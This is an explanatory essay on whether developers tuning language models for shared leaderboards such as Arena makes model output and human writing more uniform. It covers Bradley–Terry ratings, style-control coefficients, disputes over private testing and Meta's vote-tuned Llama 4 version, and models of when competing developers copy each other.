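# Will optimizing AI models for shared leaderboards make human writing more alike?

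## The claim and the terms needed to test it

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Developers such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic compete on leaderboards, which are public rankings of these models by their score on a common test or by people's votes. One claim is that this competition makes human writing more uniform, because developers who optimize for the same ranking end up with models that write alike, and people who write with those models come to write alike too.

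Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2026) give the clearest general statement of the worry in *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought*, an opinion article in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*. They argue that models reproduce the most common patterns in their training text, that users absorb those patterns, and that the users' writing is then used to train later models. They expect people's style, perspectives and reasoning to narrow. Schools, books and search engines also spread uniform habits, but people had to absorb and rework that material themselves, whereas a language model supplies finished wording and arguments. Sourati and colleagues grant that some standardization helps, since it eases coordination and can reduce bias against nonstandard dialects. They also say that the field lacks studies that follow users over time. They discuss language models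 in general, and come closest to leaderboards when they suggest that training and evaluation aimed at measurable performance neglect variety in reasoning.

How much models could make writing more alike depends partly on how many people use them. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users, roughly one person in seven worldwide. That figure includes people who never ask for help with prose, so it overstates the share who write with a model. A model can directly make two people's texts more alike only if both of them use it, so the number of affected pairs grows with the square of the share of users. If the share of writers using the model rose from one in ten to one in two, the share of affected pairs would rise from one in a hundred to one in four.

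### Four links

The claim about leaderboards is longer than the one Sourati and colleagues make, and it can break in more places. It is a chain of four links:

1. **Developers optimize for a shared ranking.** This is false if the ranking does not affect how developers train their models, for instance if a change in its rules leaves the next models as they would have been. It is also false if each developer aims at a different ranking with different demands.
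2. **That optimization narrows what models write.** Models that vary as much after such tuning as before it would refute this. Proof that models are narrow is not enough to support it: if they were equally narrow before the tuning, the cause lies elsewhere.
3. **People who use the models write more alike.** An experimenter could give a random half of the participants a model and set everyone the same task. The link fails if the texts of the assisted half differ from one another as much as the texts of the other half.
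4. **The effect lasts and spreads.** The effect does not last if people return to their old variety once they put the model away. It does not spread if people who never use one go on writing as before.

The cognitive scientist Trott, in *Language models and language change*, divides the later part of the chain into three conditions. For models to change language, many people must use them, the models' text must differ from what those people would have written anyway, and exposure to it must prime them, making them more likely to reuse its words and constructions. Trott contrasts homogenization with a "nova hypothesis", in which language splinters into many small varieties, each fitted to one user or one model. A footnote adds a third possibility, that people will avoid whatever sounds like AI, such as the em-dash. Trott cautiously bets on homogenization, because most people use one of a handful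 of models and few try to draw unusual language out of them.

The links can fail separately. If the third and fourth hold but the first does not, AI is making writing more alike, but a better leaderboard would not change that. So far, researchers have mostly tested one link at a time.

### How a leaderboard ranks models

In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) sort evaluations by two properties: whether the questions are fixed or fresh, and whether the score depends on a known right answer or on human preference. The most common kind has fixed questions with right answers, such as a multiple-choice exam. It is cheap to run and repeatable, but the questions can leak into training data, and it can't score writing that has no single right answer, such as a wedding toast. It also constrains a model's prose fairly little, since only the final answer counts.

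Other leaderboards rank models by votes. On Chatbot Arena, which Chiang and colleagues built and which is now called Arena, a visitor types any request and two anonymous models answer side by side. The visitor picks the better answer, declares a tie, or marks both as bad, and the site then shows the models' names. Voters can judge the whole text, including its wording and layout.

A model's winrate is the share of comparisons in which voters prefer its answer to another model's. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes averaging these winrates as the naive way to rank. A model that had mostly met weak opponents would look better than it is. Arena uses the Bradley–Terry model instead, a formula that turns many pairwise votes into one rating per model. If models A and B have ratings $r_A$ and $r_B$, the chance that a voter prefers A is

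$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(r_B - r_A)/400}}$$

The computer adjusts the ratings until the formula's chances fit the recorded votes as closely as possible. Two models with equal ratings each have a 50% chance of winning a vote. A lead of 100 points raises the leader's chance to 64%, an example Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) use in *RSI Arena* for their own smaller voting site. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) notes that a lead of 400 points means odds of about ten to one. The formula also covers pairs of models that voters never compared. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, then A leads C by 200 and should win 76% of the votes between them.

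The 400 and the base of 10 come from Elo, the chess rating system, which Arena used at first. Elo gives recent results more weight. That suits chess players, whose skill changes, better than models that stay the same. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) confirms that Arena's current code fits a Bradley–Terry model and rescales the result to Elo's range. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion*, this method requires that comparisons be sampled without bias and that every two models be linked by matches, either directly or through other models.

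The rating's most important limitation for the claim about uniformity is that it reduces voters' preferences to a single number. A 64% winrate produces the same rating whether every voter leans slightly towards A or 64% of voters always want A and the rest never do. The formula also gives a model no credit for an answer unlike everyone else's. Arena does statistically adjust the ratings for length and formatting through style control, which has been its default view since May 2025.

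Standard tests and human votes also rank models somewhat differently, so saying that a developer optimizes for leaderboards doesn't specify what it optimizes for. Huang and colleagues had ten AI agents each turn the same raw model into an assistant, then scored the assistants on standard tests and by blind human votes. The two rankings correlated at 0.73, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The assistant with the best score on AIME 2026, a mathematics contest, ranked eighth of ten in the human votes.

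### Where in training a ranking can act

Developers make a model in stages, and the second link depends on which stage narrows the range of its output. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a very large collection, much of it from the web. The pretrained model can continue a document but is a poor assistant. The one in Huang and colleagues' experiment did not end its answers, so every agent had to train its model to stop.

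Instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning, is further training on example requests and answers. Next comes preference optimization, in which developers collect pairs of answers to the same request, labeled by people or another model to show which is better, and train the model to make answers like the preferred ones more likely. Some developers train directly on the pairs. Others first train a reward model to predict which answer people would prefer, then train the language model to produce answers that get higher scores from the reward model.

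Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, published the data, code and intermediate versions for every stage of an open model. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). For the larger version, with 32 billion parameters, pretraining and two shorter phases that strengthened skills such as mathematics and handling long documents took about 47 days in total. The rest of the training took about nine days. It also included reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check, so the three-stage account is a simplification. The team deliberately mixed instruction examples into the training before instruction tuning officially began, so the boundaries between stages are blurred too.

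A leaderboard could in principle influence any stage of training, but preference optimization is the obvious one to examine, because an Arena vote and a training example for this stage both consist of a request, two answers and a choice between them. Pretraining is the obvious rival explanation, since developers who all draw on much the same web text might get similar models even without leaderboards.

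### Within models, between models, between writers

"AI makes everything sound the same" can mean a drop in any of three kinds of diversity. Within-model diversity is how much one model's answers to the same request differ from each other. Between-model diversity is how much different models' answers to the same request differ. Between-writer diversity, which the claim is ultimately about, is how much texts by different people differ.

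Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, separate the first two as "intra-model repetition" and "inter-model homogeneity". When they asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, the answers fell into two visible clusters, a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver". A toy version with two models and four texts shows how the quantities can part company:

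| | Model A writes | Model B writes | Pairs that differ within a model | Pairs that differ between models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last year | river, weaver | river, weaver | 2 of 2 | 2 of 4 |
| This year | river, river | weaver, weaver | 0 of 2 | 4 of 4 |

Within-model diversity has fallen from its maximum to zero, while between-model diversity has doubled. The pool of four texts is unchanged, with two rivers and two weavers in both years. Something similar may be happening in real models. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared releases from 2024 to 2026 and found that outputs from the same model had become more alike, but outputs from different models had not.

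The effect on human writers depends on which models people use and how they use them. Suppose people copy the models' answers verbatim. If everyone uses model A, this year's writers all produce rivers, and between-writer diversity is zero, no matter how different model B is. If users split evenly between A and B, two random writers differ half the time, as they did last year. Market share therefore matters as much as any property of the models. But people usually bring their own requests, reject suggestions and edit, so a narrow model need not make writers equally narrow.

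Each of these measures needs a human baseline, which is the diversity of answers that people without AI give to the same request. Trott points out that although a million people almost certainly write more variously than one model, the model isn't necessarily less varied than one person, since it has been trained on far more styles than anyone could read. The right comparison for this claim is with many people, because one model may be producing text that many people would otherwise have written themselves.

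### Form, content and embedding similarity

Texts can be alike in form, meaning wording and layout, or in content, meaning the ideas. Tevet and Berant (2020), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, illustrate this with replies to someone who asks what they missed in the first 20 minutes. "Not much" and "It was pretty dull" differ in form but hardly in content, while "Pretty much everything" and "Nothing, really" differ in both. Varying form without changing content is easy, but the reverse is hard because a new idea nearly always needs new words. Tevet and Berant had people write sets of replies in which the wording always varied but the content varied in only some sets. Human raters easily told the two kinds of set apart, which counting distinct word sequences failed to do. Tevet and Berant also found that increasing the randomness of a model's word choices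 mostly changes form.

Qiu and colleagues had eight people rate 90 pairs of answers. The raters' judgments of overall similarity depended mainly on meaning, but form also had a separate effect.

Human raters are slow, so most researchers use embedding similarity. A separate model turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. If each list is treated as an arrow in a space of many dimensions, the similarity of two texts is the cosine of the angle between their arrows, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. *Sentence-BERT* (Reimers and Gurevych, 2019) made this practical by cutting the time needed to find the closest pair among 10,000 sentences from about 65 hours with an earlier model to about five seconds. Researchers score a set of texts by averaging the similarity over all pairs, and a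 higher average means lower diversity.

Average cosine similarity between embeddings is convenient but easy to misread, because it depends on the embedding model and the length of the texts. In *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, Liu and Shu (2026) ran three embedding models on Reddit comments. Random pairs of comments scored 0.92 on average with one model, 0.52 with another and 0.11 with the third. With the first model, the average similarity of 20,000 comments was 0.904 when Liu and Shu kept only the first ten words of each and 0.968 when they kept 150. If members of a forum began writing longer comments and nothing else changed, their writing would appear to be growing more alike.

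Embeddings also capture only part of a text's content and very little of its form. In Qiu and colleagues' study, embedding similarity correlated at 0.417 with people's ratings of shared meaning and at a statistically insignificant 0.140 with their ratings of shared form. One pair of answers scored 0.852 by embedding, but raters gave it two out of five for overall similarity. Such a score is hard to interpret without knowing how the same embedding model scores texts of the same length that people wrote for the same request without AI.

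## Find out what the leaderboard rewards

Arena began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. The founders turned it into a company in 2025 and shortened the name from LMArena to Arena in 2026, according to AI Engineer's *AI model evaluation and leaderboards*. Visitors still vote for free, and the income comes from AI Evaluations, a service launched in September 2025 that sells developers and other businesses a detailed analysis of how Arena's users judge their models. In *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, Constantin (2026) puts annualized revenue at $100 million by June 2026, more than triple the December rate. Customers pay by use, so the rate could fall quickly. Investors valued the company at $1.7 billion in January, as Reuters reported, and at $3.1 billion in October, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million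 Series B* (2026).

Developers who pay to learn more about Arena's votes presumably care about them, but that doesn't prove they train their models on them. Some of Arena's customers are businesses that use models rather than make them. Arena also now measures factual accuracy and how well models carry out multistep tasks, where prose style matters less.

Many votes on Arena have no winner. In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Fradkin, Si and Zervas, 2026), 17% of 128,317 Arena votes were ties and 15% rejected both answers. Huang and colleagues, whose own voting site follows Arena's method, count both kinds of vote as half a win for each model. This scoring therefore doesn't penalize either model for a fault that both answers share. If both open a wedding toast with the same stale joke and the voter rejects both, the ratings change just as they would if the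 voter had declared a tie between two superb toasts.

### Reading a style target from the votes

An analyst can find out which features of style win votes by adding them to the Bradley–Terry formula. Arena's style control works this way, and Huang and colleagues applied the same procedure to their votes:

1. For every vote, count the tokens, list items, headers and bold passages in each answer.
2. For each feature, divide the difference between the two counts by their sum. Twelve list items against four gives (12 − 4)/(12 + 4) = 0.5, and so does three against one.
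3. Rescale the results so that one unit equals one standard deviation, a measure of how much they vary from vote to vote.
4. Have the computer fit a coefficient for each feature at the same time as it fits the models' ratings.

If $z_1$ to $z_4$ are the rescaled differences and $\gamma_1$ to $\gamma_4$ the coefficients, the chance that A wins becomes

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\left(\ln 10 \cdot (r_A - r_B)/400 \; + \; \gamma_1 z_1 + \gamma_2 z_2 + \gamma_3 z_3 + \gamma_4 z_4\right)}}$$

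When two answers match in style, every $z$ is zero, so the formula reduces to the ordinary one. A positive coefficient means answers with more of the feature win more often than expected from the models' ratings alone.

Huang and colleagues held two rounds of voting, the second after the AI agents had trained their models further. The table gives the rounded coefficients for both rounds, with 95% intervals in brackets, next to the ones Arena published in 2024.

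| Feature | First round | Second round | Arena, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| List items | 0.29 (0.12 to 0.49) | 0.22 (0.07 to 0.37) | 0.03 |
| Bold passages | 0.22 (0.03 to 0.45) | −0.01 (−0.16 to 0.16) | 0.02 |
| Length in tokens | 0.17 (−0.04 to 0.37) | 0.39 (0.24 to 0.56) | 0.25 |
| Headers | −0.01 (−0.19 to 0.17) | 0.12 (−0.02 to 0.25) | 0.02 |

In the first round, when two models have equal ratings, an answer that is one standard deviation ahead in list items should win 57% of the votes instead of 50%, the same share it would win with a 51-point rating lead. The same advantage in bold passages is equivalent to a 39-point lead, and in length to a 29-point lead. An answer with all three advantages should win about two-thirds of the votes.

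Those figures are shaky. They rest on 795 votes and 11 models, and the interval for length includes zero. In the second round, with 1,096 votes, length had the largest coefficient and bold text had no effect. On Arena itself, length accounted for nearly all of the style effect in 2024. All three sets of coefficients are positive for length and for list items, so a developer could reasonably infer that voters tend to prefer longer answers with more lists. It is uncertain how strong that preference is and which feature matters most.

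The coefficients also describe a correlation, since nobody showed voters the same answer in two formats. In the first round, the longer answer won 72% of the votes that had a winner. Its share was 57% when the two answers were nearly equal in length and 81% when it was more than 6.7 times as long. But a fifth of the lowest-rated model's answers were stubs of under 150 characters. A voter who rejects a stub wants a complete answer and may not like padding. To separate a preference for completeness from a preference for length, an experimenter would have to ask people to vote on versions of an answer with the same content but different lengths and layouts.

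Style still made a large difference to the ratings. Without style control, the ten agent-trained models' ratings spanned 365 points, so the best should beat the worst in 89% of votes. With it, they spanned 208 points, so the best should win 77% of votes when the two answers match in style. The version that the chipmaker Nvidia had trained from the same raw model led the best agent-trained model by 21 points, but style control erased that lead.

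### What developers do with the votes

If voters reward a style, developers still have to notice it and respond. *The Leaderboard Illusion* is the main study of their opportunities to do so. It combines records of about two million Arena votes on 243 models from 42 developers, covering January 2024 to April 2025. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, a developer that competes on Arena, and they began the study after noticing that Arena was showing visitors one of their models less often than its rivals.

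"The Leaderboard Illusion" reports that some developers tested many unreleased versions of a model on Arena and published only the best result. Meta privately tested 27 versions in a single month before it released Llama 4. Access to data was also uneven. The paper estimates that Google had received 19.2% of all Arena data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 models with downloadable weights had received 29.7% between them.

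To find out how much such data could help, the team trained a model on mixtures with different amounts of it. The model's win rate on a test called ArenaHard was 23.5% with no Arena data in the mixture and 49.9% when Arena data made up 70% of it.

LMArena disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. The company said that any developer may test as many versions as its capacity allows, and that it had helped Cohere test nine, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI. It also pointed out that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 items, with answers judged by a language model rather than by human votes. That last objection is fair, because the experiment shows that training on Arena data can move a model much closer to what an automated judge prefers on Arena-like requests, but not how many places the model would climb on Arena or whether any company has trained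 this way.

The two sides also disagree about private testing. Every rating contains some random error, so the highest of 27 ratings is probably too high. In a simulation for *The Leaderboard Illusion*, the best of 20 versions gained about 100 points. LMArena objected that the simulation used an arbitrary amount of random variation. It estimated that luck adds about 11 points after 50 versions and 3,000 votes, and that this gain shrinks as new votes come in. Its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, added that versions of a model can also differ in their true scores, and that helping developers pick the best one is part of a benchmark's purpose.

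Arena's defense matters more to the claim about uniformity than the dispute about luck does. A developer that tests 27 versions and releases the one voters like best has moved its model towards the voters' taste, even if every rating is accurate. Arena doesn't deny this, and The Decoder quotes its response that if testing helps models "optimize for millions of people's preferences, that's a positive thing." *The Leaderboard Illusion* proposes a cap on private versions, for example three at a time, which would slow developers' search for the version voters like best. Its other main proposal, that Arena publish every score, would make the ranking less misleading but give developers no reason to stop searching.

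The clearest case of a company tailoring a model to win votes came in April 2025, when Meta's Llama 4 Maverick rose to second place on Arena. Users who tried the public model were puzzled, because it seemed worse than models ranked below it. *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* reports that Meta had entered a different version, "optimized for conversationality". In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), Arena wrote that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena also released more than 2,000 of its matches, added the public version to the site and changed its rules.

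This episode supports the first link in the chain better than any statistic, since a large developer did tune a model for a shared ranking. It supports the later links less well because Meta released a different version from the one voters liked. The style of the version they liked could hardly have influenced people who wrote with Llama 4.

Surge AI argues that Arena's voters skim for two seconds and favor long, decorated answers over correct ones. The company sells human evaluation, so it has a commercial interest in discrediting free votes. Its main example is Maverick, whose Arena version, when asked what time it was, replied with several bulleted options, bold text and emojis but never gave the time. Surge AI's staff also reviewed 500 votes and disagreed with 52% of them. Some of those voters were plainly wrong, such as one who chose an answer claiming that a 9-inch round cake pan is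 the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one. But the 52% includes both errors of fact and differences of taste. Fradkin and colleagues, working with far more votes, estimated that voters value accuracy most in an answer, although a language model judged the accuracy.

Huang and colleagues' second round comes closest to a controlled test of how developers use votes, though the developers were AI agents. Each agent received 213 to 276 of its own model's matches, with the votes, and had three days to improve the model. Nobody told the agents which qualities won votes. One agent concluded that length was "the only lever" and changed its system prompt and training answers to encourage longer responses. The median response from the model with the stubs grew from 61 tokens to 508, and its gap to Nvidia's version shrank from 207 points to 35.

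Five of the ten models wrote longer answers than before and five wrote shorter ones. Their median lengths converged, from a range of 61–523 tokens to 305–508. Even without the model that had given stubs, the range shrank from 269–523 to 305–468. We would expect this if the votes were pushing all the models towards a similar length, but the evidence is weak. Each agent did only one run, visitors asked different questions in the two rounds, and no comparison group had the extra three days without the votes. One agent lengthened its model's answers without training on its votes.

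### Whether voters share one taste

A leaderboard sets a common target only if its voters want roughly the same thing, or if its ranking treats them as if they did. Fradkin and colleagues tested how far tastes differ, using English-language votes from the summer of 2024 and from April to July 2025. They scored each answer for accuracy and recorded thirteen other features, including length, lists, tables, emojis, readability and tone. Their statistical model allows each user to weigh these differently, and uses the votes to estimate the average weights and how much they vary between users. They found that users differed widely in how much they cared about accuracy and in their taste for length and tables.

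They then calculated what those differences are worth. They gathered answers from ten models to 4,916 requests and took the model with the best average appeal, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, as the one to beat. The winrates are predictions from the fitted votes, since no one voted on these choices live:

| What guides the choice of answer | Predicted winrate against always using Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|
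| The request only | 54% |
| The user only, with one model for all that user's requests | 55% |
| The user and the request | 65% |

With both kinds of information, the most frequently chosen model supplied only 29% of the answers. The selected models averaged 63 on an index of standard tests, compared with 70 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. So the model with the highest average rating is often not the one a particular voter would like best.

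That rule gave 53% of users a model other than the one with the best average appeal, yet the predicted winrate rose only to 55%, five points above even. Choosing among finished answers one by one produced the larger gain. Fradkin and colleagues found that the appeal of a model's answers to the same request varies a good deal between attempts. People's tastes differ, then, but switching models satisfies them only slightly better, perhaps because the models' consistent habits are not very different.

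A leaderboard with one rating per model hides these differences. If a third of voters want two plain sentences and the rest want a formatted page, the ranking favors models that produce the page.

Tastes could also shift over time, which would change what developers have to optimize for. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, examined 1,260,967 Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024, all on pairs of models that had not changed over that period. Voters became harder to please. For the same pair of models, the share of votes that rejected both answers rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, from an average of 17.1%. Among fourteen pairs that were often compared in both years, the share rose in every pair, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. The arrival of fussier voters cannot fully explain the rise, because voters whom Chen and colleagues could follow for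 at least a month, by an identifier based on their network address, also grew harsher.

Voters' preference between the two answers hardly changed. In 2024, when most of the votes came in, the stronger model's share of the votes that had a winner showed no trend. A developer who had worked out early that year which models voters preferred would still have been right in August. The records that Chen and colleagues used leave out the wording of the answers, so they can't show whether voters had tired of a particular style. If voters had been tiring of a style that all the models shared, they would have rejected both answers more often. A formula that counts a double rejection as a tie would reflect that only as slightly smaller gaps between the models.

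### What style control can't remove

Style control removes most of the ranking advantage a model gains from long or heavily formatted answers. It became Arena's default the month after the Llama 4 episode, and it should weaken the incentive to add bullets for their own sake. But it doesn't change the votes themselves, so a developer that trains on raw votes, as most of the agents in Huang and colleagues' second round did, still teaches its model whatever the voters favored.

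The adjustment may also be incomplete. Across the ten agent-trained models in the first round, median answer length correlated with the rating at 0.78 before style control and 0.72 after it. Either the models that wrote more were better, or the adjustment's four counts don't capture everything voters like about a long answer.

Those four counts leave out many features of style. In Fradkin and colleagues' sample, 11% of the answers contained emojis, 22% had a positive tone, and others sounded markedly assertive or tentative. Arena could add such features to its formula, since software can detect them. Typical ideas are harder to adjust for, because no count taken from one answer can show whether other models give the same idea in response to the same request. Someone who asks for a metaphor about time and gets "time is a river" may find it lovely, without knowing that thousands of other people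 got the same metaphor. They may then choose it over a stranger, slightly less polished answer, and style control would not correct for that preference.

The questions people ask on these sites also limit what we can learn about prose from the votes. In Huang and colleagues' first round, a language model classified only 7% of the questions as requests for writing, while 70% were for analysis, explanations, facts, advice or mathematics. If voters prefer lists mostly in explanations, they may not prefer them in a short story or a letter of condolence. But if developers train one model on all the votes together, it could learn to use lists there too.

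Rankings on mathematics or programming affect style less, since only the final answer or the working program counts, but format can still matter. On GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, one agent-trained model left out the required closing line in 1,504 of 1,584 answers and scored 2.3%. That requirement covers only one line, though, and the model can write the rest as it likes. Scores on two mathematics contests were nearly unrelated to the human ratings, with correlations of 0.10 and −0.30. The model with the best score on one of them, AIME 2026, earned that score through long reasoning. The voting site hides this reasoning from visitors, who sometimes got a short or forced answer at the end.

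Some automated tests reward much the same style as human voters do. On WildBench and Arena-Hard, a language model grades whole chat answers, and the results correlated with the human ratings at 0.95 and 0.85, respectively. A developer that ignored human votes and tuned its model on tests like these could therefore still be rewarded for much the same kind of answer.

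## Work out when developers gain by copying each other

Developers who optimize for the same leaderboard don't necessarily build the same kind of model. Whether they gain by copying each other depends on how the leaderboard turns users' preferences into a score. Suppose 60% of users prefer answers in lists and 40% prefer plain prose. Three developers, whose models are otherwise equally good, must each pick one style.

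If developers compete in pairwise votes, as on Arena, a lone prose model wins 40% of its comparisons with the two list models. Its developer will switch to lists, because voters would then have no reason to favor any of the three models and it would win 50%. But if each user tries all three models and keeps a favorite, the lone prose model gets 40% of the users and the list models get 30% each. Switching to lists would cut the prose model's share to 33%, so its developer sticks with prose. Neither of the other developers gains by switching to prose, because the two prose models would get only 20% each.

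Whether developers gain by copying each other depends on how many models each user chooses among at once. In pairwise votes, a minority style loses however many developers there are. When users choose among *n* models, the only model in a minority style gets more than an even share if more than one user in *n* prefers that style. With ten models, a developer gains by being the only one to offer a style that 15% of users prefer. Raghavan (2024), in *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI*, suggests testing this on a voting site that shows more than two answers at once. Similar chatbots might then split the votes, and a distinctive one could rank high even if its quality were lower.

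In the example, the prose model loses 70 rating points by standing out, because a model that wins 40% of votes is rated 70 points below its opponent. Gaps at the top of Arena are smaller. When Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, the first-ranked model beat the 20th in only 58% of votes, a gap of 56 points. A 70-point penalty would put the leader behind the model in 20th place.

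Pairwise votes can also completely hide a minority. In *Pluralistic Leaderboards*, Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues (2026) construct two populations of users who rank six models, *a* to *f*. In the first, 60% of users rank them from *a* to *f* and 40% rank them in reverse. In the second, ten equal groups each rank the models in a different order, and nobody places *f* higher than fourth. Every pairwise contest has the same result in both populations, so a Bradley–Terry ranking puts *a*, *b* and *c* on top in both. Those three include every user's favorite in the second population, but in the first they are the three that 40% of users like least. A developer who sees only the vote totals can't tell whether 40% of users like *f* best or nobody does.

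### Why a strong model spreads its strengths

In the invented example, a developer had to choose one style or the other. Donahue and Raghavan (2026), in *Impacts of Aggregation on Model Diversity and Consumer Utility*, let developers divide their effort. In their mathematical model, users bring different tasks, and each AI model delivers a certain value on each task. Users try to pick the better answer but make mistakes. If models A and B deliver values $v_A$ and $v_B$ on a task, the chance that a user picks A is

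$$P(A) = \frac{e^{v_A/\beta}}{e^{v_A/\beta} + e^{v_B/\beta}}$$

This is the Bradley–Terry formula on a different scale. The number $\beta$ sets how noisy users' choices are. When it is near zero, users always pick the better answer, and when it is very large, they pick at random. Each developer wants the highest average winrate across tasks and has a fixed total value to distribute among them, for instance by collecting training data for one task or another.

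Donahue and Raghavan work through a case with two tasks, $\beta = 1$ and one existing model that delivers a value of 5 on each task. A developer adds a new model with a total value of either 8 or 12. The winrates below are theirs, and the last two columns are calculated from their formulas for the same case.

| New model's value on the two tasks | Winrate | Weighted winrate | Average value users receive |
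|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 | 27% | 1.1 | 4.7 |
| 8 and 0 | 48% | 3.8 | 6.4 |
| 6 and 6 | 73% | 4.4 | 5.7 |
| 12 and 0 | 50% | 6.0 | 8.5 |

A developer with a total of 8 gains by specializing, because an all-rounder would be slightly worse than the existing model at everything. With a total of 12, an even split is better. Raising one task from 6 to 12 lifts the chance of winning there from 73% to 99.9%, but dropping the other from 6 to 0 cuts the chance there from 73% to under 1%. Once a model is comfortably ahead on a task, improving it further there adds almost no votes. In this case, full specialization is the best possible division when the developer's total is below 10, the existing model's total, and an even split is best when it is above 10.

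Users would prefer the specialist in both cases. Without the new model, they get an average value of 5. Adding the model with 4 and 4 lowers that to 4.7, because users sometimes pick its worse answer by mistake. Adding the specialist with 12 and 0 raises it to 8.5, because users nearly always recognize which model to use for which task.

The general theorem covers any number of tasks and existing models. If a new model's total value is $V$, there are $T$ tasks, and existing model $i$ delivers $v_{ji}$ on task $j$, the developer maximizes winrate by making it equal across all tasks whenever

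$$V \ge 2T\beta \, \max_j \ln \sum_i e^{v_{ji}/\beta}$$

In the two-task case, the theorem's threshold is 20, which is higher than necessary because the even split is best at any total above 10. A companion result shows that when all tasks have the same competition, equal winrates are not optimal if the total is at or below half the theorem's threshold.

Equal winrates across tasks can amount to copying. Suppose the existing model delivers 7 on one task and 3 on the other, and the developer again has a total of 12 to divide between them. By the same formula, the best split is now 8 and 4. The new model has the same strengths and weaknesses as its rival and is one point better on each task.

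Competing for winrate also leads developers to make similar small updates to existing models. If a model wins a task with probability $p$, a small increase in its value on that task raises its winrate in proportion to $p(1-p)$. This factor is 0.25 when two models are evenly matched and 0.09 when one wins 90% of the time, and it is the same for both models. Two competing developers therefore always want to improve on the same task, the one where they are most evenly matched. Donahue and Raghavan prove that if both cared only about the value users receive, they would never choose the same task.

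### Paying for value as well as victory

As a remedy, Donahue and Raghavan propose a score called weighted winrate, the chance that users pick a model's answer multiplied by the value it delivers. A narrow win with a superb answer therefore scores higher than a narrow win with a mediocre one. Unlike ordinary winrate, which can't exceed 100% on a task, weighted winrate keeps growing with quality. Under this score, a developer entering the market does best by putting everything into the one task with the weakest competition. Donahue and Raghavan also prove that whenever the theorem's condition holds, weighted winrate leads to more value for users than ordinary winrate does.

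For small updates, the guarantee is weaker. In one example, weighted winrate leads two developers to improve on different tasks, but users would have gained more if both had improved on the same one. This can happen only if one developer is so far behind on both tasks that improving on either mostly leads users to choose its answers over better ones.

Donahue and Raghavan then tried the idea on scores from MT-Bench-101, a benchmark that marks models out of ten on 13 conversational tasks. They took the three weakest models as the existing market and calculated how a newcomer should divide a total of 120 points among the tasks. To maximize winrate, it should score between about 6 and 10 on every task. To maximize weighted winrate, it should score 10 on twelve tasks and 0 on the other. They chose the total of 120 to bring out this contrast, but with marks capped at ten it leaves little room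 for specialization, so even the "specialist" is perfect on all but one task. They calculated these results from existing scores, and nobody trained a model under the new rule.

Weighted winrate requires a measure of how much value each answer delivered. Donahue and Raghavan suggest asking voters to rate answers from one to five stars or out of ten, but they acknowledge that leaderboards rely on comparisons because people are bad at scoring quality numerically. If every voter gave every answer five stars, weighted winrate would rank models the same way winrate does.

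Voters who rate generously could undo the remedy. If they added 10 to every rating in the two-task case, users' choices would stay the same, because those depend only on differences between ratings. But the even split of 12 would then score 11.7 and the specialist 11.0, so developers would spread their effort again. The specialist stays ahead of the even split only if the added amount is below about 7. On a five-star scale where the specialist's best answer earns five stars, a useless answer would have to earn fewer than about two. Ratings also give a developer's fans more power, because they can exaggerate how much better its answer is as well as vote for it.

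### From abilities to styles

Donahue and Raghavan's paper is about tasks that models can do, such as coding or translation. To apply it to prose, we have to treat each "task" as a group of users with its own tastes, and a model's value on that task as how much the group likes its writing.

This first requires that such groups exist and stay fairly stable. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* offers some support. It analyzes about 89,000 Arena votes on 52 models and finds that much of the apparent noise comes from groups with consistent but conflicting preferences. Language separates these groups best, far better than type of request. Grok-4, one of the top five models overall, came last among voters writing in Afro-Asiatic languages, a family that includes Arabic and Hebrew. Some groups had as few as 50 votes, so part of the disagreement may be chance, although random groups of votes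 disagreed less.

*Personalized Benchmarking* (2026) fits a separate Bradley–Terry ranking for each of 115 active Arena users. These rankings' correlations with the overall ranking average only 0.043 and range from −0.547 to 0.747. The low average may overstate how much users disagree, because one person probably casts too few votes to rank dozens of models reliably, and noisy rankings correlate weakly with anything. Fradkin and colleagues estimate that choosing the best single model for each user raises the predicted winrate only to 55%.

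A developer must also face a trade-off between the groups. With abilities, it comes from limited money and effort. With style, it is more direct, because one answer can't be both a bulleted list and unbroken prose. But a model can write lists for some people and prose for others if it has information about which they prefer. The theorem then predicts that strong models will all learn to please every group. The models would become alike in the range of styles they can write, but two users with different tastes could still get different texts.

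If a model can't tell the groups apart, it needs one default style, and as in the invented example, the majority's style wins pairwise votes. On a voting site, a model knows little about the voter except what the request reveals. The request shows the voter's language, so models can easily adapt to differences between language groups, for which the evidence is best. But it rarely shows whether the voter is tired of bullet points. Developers who tune their models on such votes therefore have more reason to converge on a default style than to make every answer the same.

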